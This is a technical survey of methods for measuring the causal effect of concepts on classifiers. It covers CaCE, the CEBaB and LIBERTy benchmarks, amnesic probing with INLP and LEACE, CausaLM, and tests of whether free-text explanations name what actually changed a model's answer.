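A minimal edit explains one answer to one input. Someone deciding whether to use a classifier often wants to know something more general, such as whether it is less likely to label a person in a photograph as a doctor if that person is a woman. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring the average change in a classifier's output when someone adds a concept to the input and keeps everything else the same. They studied only images, but other researchers have since applied the measure to text.

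### Concepts that occur together

Suppose that cars and bicycles usually appear together in a collection of street photographs. A classifier that recognises bicycles by their frames and wheels will give the label "bicycle" more often to photographs with cars than to those without, because more of them contain bicycles. Editing out the cars would not change the labels, but comparing photographs with and without cars would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on cars. Statisticians call this problem confounding, where the effect of one thing (here, bicycles) is mistaken for the effect of a concept that varies with it (cars).

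To avoid it, Goyal and colleagues start from a model of how an image comes about:

$$(C_0,\dots,C_k)=h(\epsilon_C),\qquad I=g(C_0,\dots,C_k,\epsilon_I)$$

Each concept $C_j$ is 1 if it is present in the scene and 0 if it is absent. The function $h$ determines which concepts occur together, $g$ turns the scene into an image $I$, and the two $\epsilon$ terms stand for chance. The classifier $f$ then computes its output from the image. The concepts cause the image and the image causes the output, so a concept can affect the output only through the image. An intervention, written $do(C_0=a)$, sets $C_0$ to $a$ after $h$ has determined the scene, and leaves the other concepts alone. The causal concept effect is

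$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0,f)=\mathbb{E}_g\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C_0=1)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_g\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C_0=0)\bigr]$$

This is the expected output with the concept set to 1, minus the expected output with it set to 0. Medical researchers would call it an average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment. The plain comparison of photographs uses the same formula without the $do$, so other concepts can differ between the two groups.

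The definition assumes that one can change a concept alone, which is not always possible. For example, changing a daytime scene to a night scene also removes the sunshine. The effect also depends on $g$, so the same classifier may rely on a concept in street scenes but not in catalogue photographs. Because the effect is an average, it can be zero even when a concept has a strong influence, as when the concept raises the output by 0.4 on half of the images and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half.

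### The coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues first tested the measure on images they generated themselves, so that they could carry out the intervention exactly. Each image contained one bar, which a network had to label horizontal or vertical. The concept was the bar's colour, red or green. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, so a network could have labelled 90% of the images correctly from colour alone. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change its label, and the causal concept effect was zero.

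Goyal et al. compared this with TCAV, a 2018 method that finds a direction for a concept in the network's representations and measures how sensitive each class score is to movement along it. TCAV gave colour an importance of 1.0, the highest possible score. They attribute this to the correlation between colour and class. A plausible explanation is that most green examples were vertical, so the direction TCAV found for "green" also pointed partly towards "vertical", which the network did use.

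The table gives results for four other mixtures of colours. The exact effect comes from recolouring the bars, and the plain comparison is the difference in average output between bars of the two colours.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Exact effect | Decoder estimate | Encoder–decoder estimate | Plain comparison | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
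| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

When only 1% of the bars had the less common colour for their class, the network did learn to rely on colour, with an effect of 0.58. Its TCAV score was 1.0, the same as for the network that ignored colour, so TCAV could not have helped someone decide which of the two networks to trust.

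### Estimating the effect with a generative model

Ordinary photographs have no program that can redraw them with one concept changed, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model, a conditional variational autoencoder, to approximate $g$. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code, the class label and the concept label.

- The decoder estimate starts from a random code. The decoder draws two images from it, one with the concept and one without, and the classifier runs on both. The estimate is the average difference over many codes.
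- The encoder–decoder estimate starts from a real image. The encoder produces its code, the decoder redraws the image with the opposite concept label, and the estimate compares the classifier's outputs on the real and the redrawn image. It can therefore measure the effect on chosen images, such as those that the classifier gets wrong.

On the bars, the decoder estimate was always within 0.05 of the exact effect. The encoder–decoder estimate was about half the exact effect in two cases, and in the last row of the table it missed the network's reliance on colour almost entirely. It was also too low when the researchers pasted a cut-out object into 99% of bathroom scenes and 1% of shower scenes. The exact effect there was 0.69, the decoder estimate 0.65 and the encoder–decoder estimate 0.35. On coloured handwritten digits, both estimates were accurate. The encoder–decoder estimate may fail partly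 because the code of a real image already contains the concept, so the decoder partly redraws it whatever the label. Errors in drawing may also matter more when only one of the two images is generated.

The generative model can also be confounded, since it learns from the same data as the classifier. If bicycles and cars usually appear together, it may add a car whenever the label specifies a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. The first uses the class label itself as the concept, which should produce a large effect. On the digits, the effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The second adds a random concept unrelated to the class, which should have no effect, and the measured effect on the digits was 0.003. These checks can reveal some bad estimates, but not necessarily all of them.

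Real photographs offer no exact effect to compare with, so Goyal et al. used StarGAN, another generative model that can change hair colour realistically, as the reference when measuring how much blonde hair affected a classifier that labelled celebrities as male or female. With blonde hair on 99% of the women and 1% of the men, the reference effect was 0.523 and the encoder–decoder estimate was 0.513. This agreement is weaker evidence than the results on the bars, because the reference also came from comparing real images with generated ones and may share the same errors.

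### Another paper by the same first author

Yash Goyal was also the first author of *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which explains how a network classifies single images. The method takes an image and a second image that the network assigns to another class, and divides the network's internal representation of each into a grid of cells. It then copies cells from the second image into the first, always choosing the copy that most raises the score of the other class, until the label changes. To explain why a bird is a crested auklet rather than a red-faced cormorant, the method marks the beaks of both birds. When the other species had similar attributes, changing a bird's label took an average of 5.3 copied cells out of 49.

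The paper also tested whether such explanations help people learn to tell birds apart. Graduate students who saw them after making mistakes in training scored 78.8% on new images, compared with 74.3% for those who saw important regions highlighted and 71.1% for those who were told only that they were wrong. With 26 students, the advantage over highlights could easily be due to chance.

Citations to "Goyal et al. (2019)" can refer to either paper. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which removes properties from a language model's representations, cites the paper on the causal concept effect as earlier work that intervenes on the input.

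### The same calculation for reviews

For text, the concept might be praise for the food in a restaurant review. The table shows four invented pairs of reviews that differ only in the opinion of the food, and the probability that an imaginary classifier assigns to the label "positive" for each review.

| Service in both versions | Output with "Great food" | Output with "Bad food" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
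| "friendly waiter" | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| "quick service" | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| "rude waiter" | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| "slow service" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The causal concept effect is the average of the four differences:

$$\frac{0.35+0.25+0.25+0.35}{4}=0.30$$

Now suppose that restaurants with good food also tend to have good service, and that diners wrote only four of these eight reviews: the two that praise both and the two that criticise both. The plain comparison gives

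$$\frac{0.95+0.90}{2}-\frac{0.10+0.05}{2}=0.85$$

This is almost three times the effect of the food. Comparing good and bad service with the food held fixed confirms that the remaining 0.55 is the effect of the service. Anyone who wants to measure the two effects separately has to obtain the four reviews that nobody wrote.

### CEBaB: people write the missing reviews

Crowdworkers supplied such missing versions for *CEBaB* by editing restaurant reviews. The dataset covers four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise), and a review can describe each one positively, negatively or not at all. In a simplified example from the paper, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has an overall rating of four stars. Changing the waiter to friendly raises the rating to five, and changing the lobster to terrible lowers it to two. For 99% of the edits, at least three of five other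 workers agreed that the edited concept had the intended value.

The benchmark compares explainers on single reviews as well as on averages. For a review $x$ in which concept $C$ has value $c$, and its edited version $x'$ with value $c'$, the individual causal concept effect is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_f(x,x')=f(x')-f(x)$$

where $f$ gives a probability for each star rating, so the effect is a list of five changes. An explainer has to predict this list without access to $x'$. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and the actual list over all pairs of reviews.

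*CEBaB* uses three distances, which penalise different mistakes. In a simpler example with two labels, the actual effect of an edit is (−0.3, +0.3). An explainer that predicts (−0.6, +0.6) has the right direction but doubles the size. Its error is 0 by cosine distance, which measures only direction, and 0.42 by difference in length, which measures only size. An explainer that predicts (+0.3, −0.3) has the right size but the wrong direction, so its difference in length is 0 and its cosine distance is 2, the maximum. The Euclidean distance penalises both explainers, with errors of 0.42 for the first and 0.85 for the second.

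The edits also show what a classifier has learned. When the opinion of the food changed from negative to positive, a fine-tuned BERT model's rating rose by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in the crowdworkers' own ratings. For service, the model's rating rose by 1.42 stars and the workers' by only 0.98, so the model apparently gave service more weight than people do.

*CEBaB* tested six explainers, including TCAV and CausaLM, which trains a copy of the language model to lose a concept, against a simple baseline, and most did badly. To predict the effect of better service on a review, the baseline randomly picks another real review with the desired opinions of all four concepts and runs the classifier on it. For BERT, no method beat this baseline on any of the three distances, and only two matched it on any. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the results partly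 reflected how much information each method had. The baseline uses predicted labels for every concept and is given the value that the concept will change to, while TCAV and CausaLM have neither.

### Language models write the missing reviews

The baseline's success suggested that an explainer should look for a good substitute for the missing text. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had a language model write one. They prompted ChatGPT to change one concept in a review while holding the confounding concepts fixed. They then ran the target model on both versions and used the difference between its outputs as the explanation. Because the new text does not depend on the target model, the same edits can explain any number of models, whereas causal proxy models must be trained separately for each target model.

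Gat and colleagues explained five models that classify restaurant reviews, from DistilBERT to a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Averaged over the three distances, the error was 0.30 for ChatGPT with three examples in the prompt and 0.58 for the baseline from *CEBaB*. A much smaller T5 model, trained on pairs of reviews and human edits, had a slightly lower error, 0.28.

Generating text is slow, so they also developed a faster method that searches existing reviews for a match. They train an encoder to place each review close to good substitutes and far from bad ones. For the review of the lobster and the rude waiter, the best substitute is the same review with a friendly waiter. "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" is acceptable, since it expresses the right opinions about different dishes. A version that drops the decor and keeps the rude waiter is a bad substitute,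 because it changes the wrong concept. ChatGPT writes the edited examples during training, but the finished method does not need it and is up to 1,000 times faster than generating text. Its error was 0.52, which fell to 0.09 when they added the human edits to the reviews it searched, so the encoder usually picked a good substitute if there was one.

The paper also sets a minimum standard for explainers whose scores have no natural unit. An explainer is order-faithful if it scores one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. Gat and colleagues prove that an explainer that relies only on observed data cannot always meet this standard. For any process that produces the data, there is a second process, with a hidden confounder, that yields the same observed texts but reverses the order of two effects on some model. Given the same data, the explainer gives the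 same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. They also prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, assuming the approximations produce, on average, the same predictions as a real intervention. Only experiments can show whether a language model's edits meet that condition.

### LIBERTy: counterfactuals from a known process

Human edits are a questionable standard for such experiments, because they too are guesses about what the diner would have written. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with texts from a fully defined process. The three datasets in *LIBERTy* are interviews with nurses, for predicting workplace violence; medical forum posts, for identifying a disease; and personal statements by job applicants, for rating the candidate. The process generates each text in four steps.

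1. A set of equations with random noise determines the values of at least eight concepts, such as age, education and work experience.
2. The program picks a persona, consisting of a few invented facts about the writer, and a template that fixes the structure of the text.
3. GPT-4o writes the text from the concept values, persona and template, without random sampling.
4. For the counterfactual, the program changes one concept, recalculates every concept that depends on it with the same noise, and has GPT-4o write the text again from the same persona and template.

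The table shows average errors on both benchmarks for four ways of finding a substitute text. The benchmarks use different texts and target models, so errors should only be compared within a column.

| Source of the substitute text | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|
| A language model edits the original | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| A text with the desired concept values, according to a classifier | 0.58 | 0.45 |
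| The most similar text, according to a general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| The most similar text, according to an encoder trained on the target model's task | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Edits by a language model went from best to worst, the encoder trained on the task went from worst to best, and the other two methods kept their places. The edits also put two changes in the right order only about half the time, roughly as often as guessing would. Toker and colleagues argue that the earlier benchmark rewarded language models for editing as people do, with small changes to short texts, and not for estimating causal effects. The small T5 model's success on *CEBaB* fits this argument, since the model was trained to imitate human editors.

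But the two benchmarks also measure different effects. Goyal and colleagues defined the effect of a concept with all other concepts held fixed, and the crowdworkers followed the same rule. In *LIBERTy*, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, because the equations make these depend on gender. The measured effect therefore combines the classifier's response to gender with its response to any resulting changes in education and work experience. An explainer that edits only the gender may describe the classifier correctly and still get a poor score. The best prompt allowed such dependent concepts to vary, but the language model had to estimate by how much. Matching has an advantage because it selects from texts that the same equations produced.

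Even the best method is far from reliable on a general-purpose model. The trained encoder had an error of 0.16 when explaining DeBERTa, a small model fine-tuned on the same task, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. Work experience, education and race had the largest effects on GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants. The trained encoder's top three included age instead of race, so an auditor who relied on it might have stopped looking for racial bias.

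Toker and colleagues also used the counterfactuals to measure how sensitive each target model was to each concept, by adding up the absolute changes in its output probabilities. Changing an applicant's age changed GPT-4o's output by 0.36 on average, whereas the equations implied a change of 0.91 in the true rating. Toker and colleagues suggest that training against bias made the model less sensitive to demographic concepts. The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4o was also the least sensitive of the five models to a non-demographic concept, general weakness as a symptom of disease, and it had not been trained on these datasets, so it could not have learned the invented relationships from them. In the interviews with nurses, it was the most sensitive of the five to race, at 0.72, although the equations implied only 0.48.

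## Removing a property from a model's representations: Elazar et al. (2021)

An editor can rewrite a review to say that the food is bad, but some properties of a text can't be edited this way. In "The dog ran home", the word "ran" is a verb, and an editor can't change that without changing the word or the sentence. To find out whether a language model relies on parts of speech, researchers therefore have to intervene on its representations.

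Researchers usually studied representations by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from them. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 92% accuracy, the representations contain that information, but the model may never use it. To support this distinction, Elazar et al. (preprint 2020, journal version 2021) cite earlier findings that probes can score above chance on linguistically meaningless labels and that models encode some properties their task doesn't require.

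Their alternative, amnesic probing, deletes the property from the vectors and runs the rest of the model on the edited vectors. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, deleting them should make its predictions worse.

### Projecting a property away

To delete a property, Elazar and colleagues use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020. It works in three steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors. For each class it learns a weight vector $w$, and it scores a representation $h$ by $w\cdot h$.
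2. Remove from every representation the part that lies along the weight vectors, so that all the scores become zero. The vectors with a score of zero form the classifier's null space.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and repeat, until the latest classifier is within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

For a single weight vector of length 1, the projection is

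$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

Take $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $h=(3,\,1)$. The score is $0.6\times3+0.8\times1=2.6$, so the part of $h$ along $w$ is $2.6\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(1.56,\,2.08)$. Subtracting it leaves $(1.44,\,-1.08)$, which has a score of $0.6\times1.44-0.8\times1.08=0$. The vector $(3.6,\,1.8)$ has a higher score, 3.6, but subtracting its part along $w$ also leaves $(1.44,\,-1.08)$, so later parts of the model receive the same vector in both cases.

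One round of INLP is rarely enough, because a new classifier can often predict the property from other directions. Each round removes one direction per class. With 12 parts of speech as the classes, INLP took 22 rounds and removed 264 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors.

Removing that many directions will probably harm a model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues add a control that removes the same number of random directions. They conclude that the model uses the property only if INLP does more harm than the control.

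A further control restores the property by attaching 32 numbers that represent the correct label to each altered vector, then retraining the output step to use them. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss; otherwise, INLP must have removed something else as well. This control is lenient because the retrained step may compensate for other damage. Attaching the labels and retraining also raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed.

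### What BERT lost

The table shows results for BERT's last layer when the word to predict is visible in the input, so the model only has to reproduce it. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The last four columns show how often BERT predicted the right word.

| Property | Probe accuracy (baseline) | Directions removed | Intact | Random directions removed | Property removed | Property given back |
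|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 (11.44) | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
| Part of speech, fine (45 classes) | 89.50 (13.22) | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
| Part of speech, coarse (12 classes) | 92.34 (31.76) | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 93.53 (86.09) | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 (59.25) | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
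| End of a phrase | 83.09 (58.51) | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |

The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property is for coarse part of speech. Removing it lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, whereas removing random directions lowered it by less than five points. Giving the part-of-speech labels back raised accuracy above its original level. Phrase boundaries gave the clearest negative result. A probe can easily detect them, but BERT predicted words slightly better after they were removed, which shows that a model's last layer can encode a property that the model doesn't use.

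Elazar and colleagues repeated the tests with the word hidden from BERT, which is how BERT had learned to predict words. The intact model was right 57% of the time. Removing coarse part of speech lowered this to 33.28%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.55%. Removing phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends.

Removing part-of-speech information mostly hurt BERT's predictions of grammatical words. Accuracy on hidden determiners such as "the" dropped from 82.29% to 16.64%, and on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28%. On nouns it dropped only from 42.91% to 34.26%. English has few determiners, so knowing that the hidden word is one leaves few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun still leaves thousands. Without the information, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". At 12,700 positions that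 held a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, the intact model predicted a noun or verb 200 times and the altered one 3,982 times.

### The claim about dependency labels

Removing dependency labels caused the largest fall in the table, and Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs them to predict words. The random control gives little support for this conclusion. INLP removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy to 12.31%, so the choice of directions accounts for only about 5 of the 87 points lost. Giving the labels back restored accuracy to only 73.78%, so INLP had also removed other information that BERT needed.

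When the word is hidden, both figures are 4.67%. INLP removed 820 directions in this case, more than the vectors have dimensions, so both procedures presumably deleted everything and left BERT giving the same answer every time. This test therefore cannot show whether BERT uses dependency labels.

The number of directions removed affects the other comparisons too. In the table, the more directions removed for a property, the more accuracy the model lost. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues warn against concluding that one property matters more than another.

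Elazar et al. also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance. They give a Spearman rank correlation of 8.5, apparently a percentage, with a p-value of 0.871. Recomputed from their table, the correlation between probe accuracy and the accuracy lost when the property is removed is −0.09. But with only six properties, a correlation would have to be nearly perfect to be statistically significant. The result also depends on how the probes are scored. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy, 93.53%, but always guessing the most common class gives 86.09%. If each probe is scored by its points above this kind of baseline, the rank correlation is 0.77. Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model does not necessarily use a property that a probe can read, because the model ignores them even though a probe can read them, and one such case is enough to support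 the claim.

### Removing a property from earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues also deleted properties from each of BERT's 12 layers in turn. An influential 2019 study had located part of speech in the early layers, based on where probes could extract it. When the word was visible, a probe could extract its part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but deleting that property reduced word-prediction accuracy most at layer 11, by 41 points. When the word was hidden, deletion mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract part of speech accurately only from the last layers.

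Small effects in early layers are hard to interpret, because later layers can rebuild what INLP has deleted. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probe accuracy on the layers above fell by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points when they removed it from a later layer. So an early deletion may do little harm even if the model normally uses the property there. Later layers rebuilt less when the word was hidden. After a deletion at layer 2, probe accuracy was no higher than 42.1% at any later layer.

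Part of the reason is that INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find. This matters less at the last layer, because the step that turns the vector into a choice of word is treated as linear. The layers in between are nonlinear and can use information that INLP leaves behind.

### A probe finds more than the concept

A more basic objection is that the deleted directions may encode something other than the concept. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can rely on any feature that correlates with the label. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even in ideal conditions, where the concept has its own separate features and a probe could reach perfect accuracy using only those.

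Their proof concerns classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. If those examples also differ in some feature of the main task, giving that feature a little weight increases their distance from the boundary. The probe will therefore use the feature even though it gains no accuracy.

For example, let the first number in the earlier vector encode a person's gender and the second their profession. A classifier that uses only the sign of the second number gives the same answer for $(3,\,1)$ and $(-3,\,1)$, two people of different gender in the same profession. An ideal gender probe would have the weights $(1,\,0)$, and removing that direction would leave $(0,\,1)$ for both. But suppose the probe has learned $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which also distinguishes these two people. Projection then turns $(3,\,1)$ into $(1.44,\,-1.08)$ and $(-3,\,1)$ into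 $(-2.4,\,1.8)$. The second numbers now have different signs, so the classifier's answer depends on gender, which it didn't before.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem experimentally. They trained classifiers not to use a concept by giving them only examples with the same value of it. Applying INLP should not reduce such a classifier's accuracy. In one task, a model judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Accuracy fell to chance if the concept and the task label were correlated at all in the data given to INLP. In two tasks with tweets, with the author's gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60%. Amnesic probing would have led researchers to conclude wrongly that these classifiers used the concepts.

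Stopping INLP early doesn't solve this. Kumar and colleagues used artificial sentences in which the concept and the task label agreed 80% of the time. At the step where accuracy first dropped, changing the concept in the text changed the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger change than before INLP.

The random control would probably not catch the error, because the classifier does use the direction removed by mistake. Giving the property back should be more likely to catch it. If the concept and the task label agree in 80% of cases, the concept labels alone can restore accuracy only to about 80%, and the remaining shortfall would reveal the damage.

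### Removing fewer directions

INLP's successors try to delete the property with less damage. *LEACE* (2023) starts from a theorem about when a linear classifier can learn nothing about a concept. This happens exactly when the average vector is the same for every class:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every class } i$$

Here $X$ is the representation and $Z$ the concept. "Learn nothing" means that under any convex loss, the usual kind of training objective, the best linear classifier ignores the vector. It is therefore enough to remove the differences between the averages, without training a series of probes. Of all the linear maps with an added constant that do this, the one that changes the vectors least is

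$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. *LEACE* also introduces concept scrubbing, which applies the formula to each layer in turn to stop later layers from rebuilding the concept.

Mean projection, a simpler method, takes the difference between each class's average vector and the average of all the others, and removes these directions in a single projection. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original experiments with all three methods. Each cell in the table gives BERT's accuracy on visible words after removing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. The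 intact model scored 94.12%.

| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, repeated | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

INLP failed its random control on two of the three properties, dependency labels and fine part of speech. It removed 779 directions for the first and 765 for the second, and removing as many random directions did even more harm. The newer methods removed only 41 and 45 directions. Removing that few random directions did almost no harm, while removing the property did clearly more.

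The claim about dependency labels therefore holds in a weaker form. BERT does use information linked to them, but removing it lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 87. The effect also appears when the word is hidden, where the original comparison was a tie. In that condition, accuracy falls from 56.98% to 44.61% with mean projection and to 48.20% with LEACE. Fine part of speech now has the largest effect of the three. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs, but say that results were similar where they repeated them.

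Neither method removes everything that a model could use. For example, if each vector is a single number, with nouns at −2 and 2 and verbs at −1 and 1, both classes average 0, so the condition in *LEACE* holds. But squaring the number gives 4 for every noun and 1 for every verb, so the two are still perfectly separable. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tests erased vectors with nonlinear classifiers for this reason.

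Correlated properties also remain a problem. If most of the women in a dataset are nurses and most of the men are surgeons, the average vectors for women and men will differ in profession as well as gender, and both methods will remove some of each. SPLINCE, a later variant of LEACE that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* examines, protects the correlation between the vectors and one chosen task label, but its user must know in advance what to protect. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses separate probes to check how completely an intervention removes a property and how much else it disturbs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, still lists clean erasure as an assumption behind conclusions from amnesic probing.

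Another option is to change a property's value instead of deleting it, since every real word has a part of speech. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) uses INLP to split a word's vector into a part that encodes whether the word is inside a relative clause and a part that doesn't, then sets the first part to indicate either inside or outside. In the worked example, reversing the removed part $(1.56,\,2.08)$ instead of deleting it would give $(-0.12,\,-3.16)$. *MidSteer* (2026) similarly extends the mathematics of LEACE from erasing a concept's correlation with the vectors to reversing it.

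### CausaLM: retraining the model to forget

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, don't alter the vectors of a finished model. They train a second copy of BERT to produce vectors without the concept, and try to protect correlated concepts by naming them. The copy continues BERT's original training with two extra terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{sentences}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{control}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}$$

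The first two terms are BERT's own tasks, filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. The third trains the copy to keep a control concept, such as race. The last has a minus sign, so the copy's loss falls when a classifier fails to detect the concept under study, such as gender. That classifier is trained at the same time to detect the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this last term. Feder and colleagues then train one classifier on the original BERT and another on the copy. Their estimate of the concept's effect is the average difference between the two classifiers' output probabilities.

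They tested this on 33,738 sentences built from templates, with classifiers that predict a person's mood. One can measure the true effect of gender in such sentences by changing "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" to "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym". The table compares the true effect with three estimates, including one from simply comparing sentences about the two groups.

| Concept and training data | True effect | CausaLM | INLP | Plain comparison |
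|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, unrelated to mood | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| Gender, strongly related to mood | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |
| Race, unrelated to mood | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| Race, strongly related to mood | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.190 |

CausaLM's estimates are always within 0.04 of the true effect, while INLP overestimates it every time, by a factor of about 40 when race has almost no effect. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP does badly because it cannot protect control concepts. CausaLM's errors are still large relative to the smallest effects. For example, it gives an estimate of 0.046 when the true effect is 0.014. This may be because CausaLM's estimate adds up absolute differences, so random differences between the two classifiers cannot cancel out.

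Retraining produces a different model, whose answers don't show directly what the target model would have done without the concept. Elazar and colleagues rejected this kind of training for that reason, and because earlier work had found that it leaves some of the information behind. Kumar and colleagues found the same when they trained a classifier and an opposing probe together. The classifier still relied on the concept, and a classifier that had previously ignored it began to use it. CausaLM separates removing the concept from training for the final task, which may avoid part of the problem, but it still failed to beat the simple baseline on *CEBaB*.

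### Turning an altered representation back into text

Accuracy figures don't show what else was removed from the vector along with the concept. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) show such changes by turning the altered vector back into text. They encode a short biography as a single vector, change its gender information, and pass the result to a model trained to reconstruct texts from vectors. This model generates an initial text, encodes it, compares the result with the altered vector, and corrects the text over several rounds.

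They compared LEACE with MiMiC, a method that shifts the vectors for one gender until their average and spread match those for the other. MiMiC usually had the intended effect. The annotators identified the subject as male in 82% of the biographies it had changed from female to male, compared with 3% of the originals. In the other direction, the share identified as female rose from 10% to 86%.

Erasing gender with LEACE made most biographies of women read as male rather than neutral. The share that annotators identified as male rose from 11% to 66%, and they marked only 8% as unclear. The reconstruction model has to use some pronoun, and here it mostly used "he". Even if the altered vector contains no linear information about gender, a model that reads it can still default to one gender.

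The texts also show which other properties changed with gender. When MiMiC made male biographies female, "hardware" and "enterprise" became less common, "maternal" and "domestic" became more common, and the title "Dr." often became "Ms". When it made female biographies male, "developer" became more common. An experimenter who used these vectors to measure the effect of gender would partly be measuring the effect of profession.

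Some of the changes come from the reconstruction itself, which alters numbers and place names even when the vector is unchanged. Avitan and colleagues therefore counted words relative to biographies that they had encoded and reconstructed without any intervention, though they acknowledge that this cannot fully separate the effects of reconstruction from those of the intervention. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid reconstruction by rerunning an altered model with the original random numbers. Their method shows what the altered model would have written, whereas *Intervention Lens* looks for an input that would have produced the altered vector.

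## Testing whether an explanation names what changed the answer

Language models usually explain their answers with free-text reasons, not counterfactual explanations. An experimenter can still test these reasons with counterfactual inputs, by checking whether the answer changes and, if it does, whether the new explanation mentions the change to the input. Since the experimenter made the change, they know what led to the new answer.

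For example, a target model that gives a reason with every label might label "The food was average, but the service was terrible" negative. The experimenter then inserts "above" before "average" and runs the model again. There are four possible outcomes.

| | The new explanation mentions the better food | The new explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The label changes to neutral | "Above-average food makes up for the service." It names what changed the label. | "The reviewer has mixed feelings." It leaves out what changed the label. |
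| The label stays negative | "The food was only above average." It blames something that made no difference. | "The service was terrible." It rightly leaves the food out. |

An explanation can therefore fail by omitting a change that mattered or by citing one that didn't. Early tests counted only the omissions.

### Inserting words that change the answer

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, trained T5 models to produce both a label and an explanation. One task was natural language inference, where the first sentence is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. The other two were answering multiple-choice questions about common sense and picking which of two sentences violates it. They also trained an editor much like MiCE's, except that it only inserts words. It tries four insertions at each of four random positions.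 If an insertion changes the label and the new explanation contains none of the inserted words, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In one example, the premise describes a musician in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The target model answered "neutral" and explained, "Not all men are tall." When the editor changed "suit" to "blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", which makes sense because the suit is black. But the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color.

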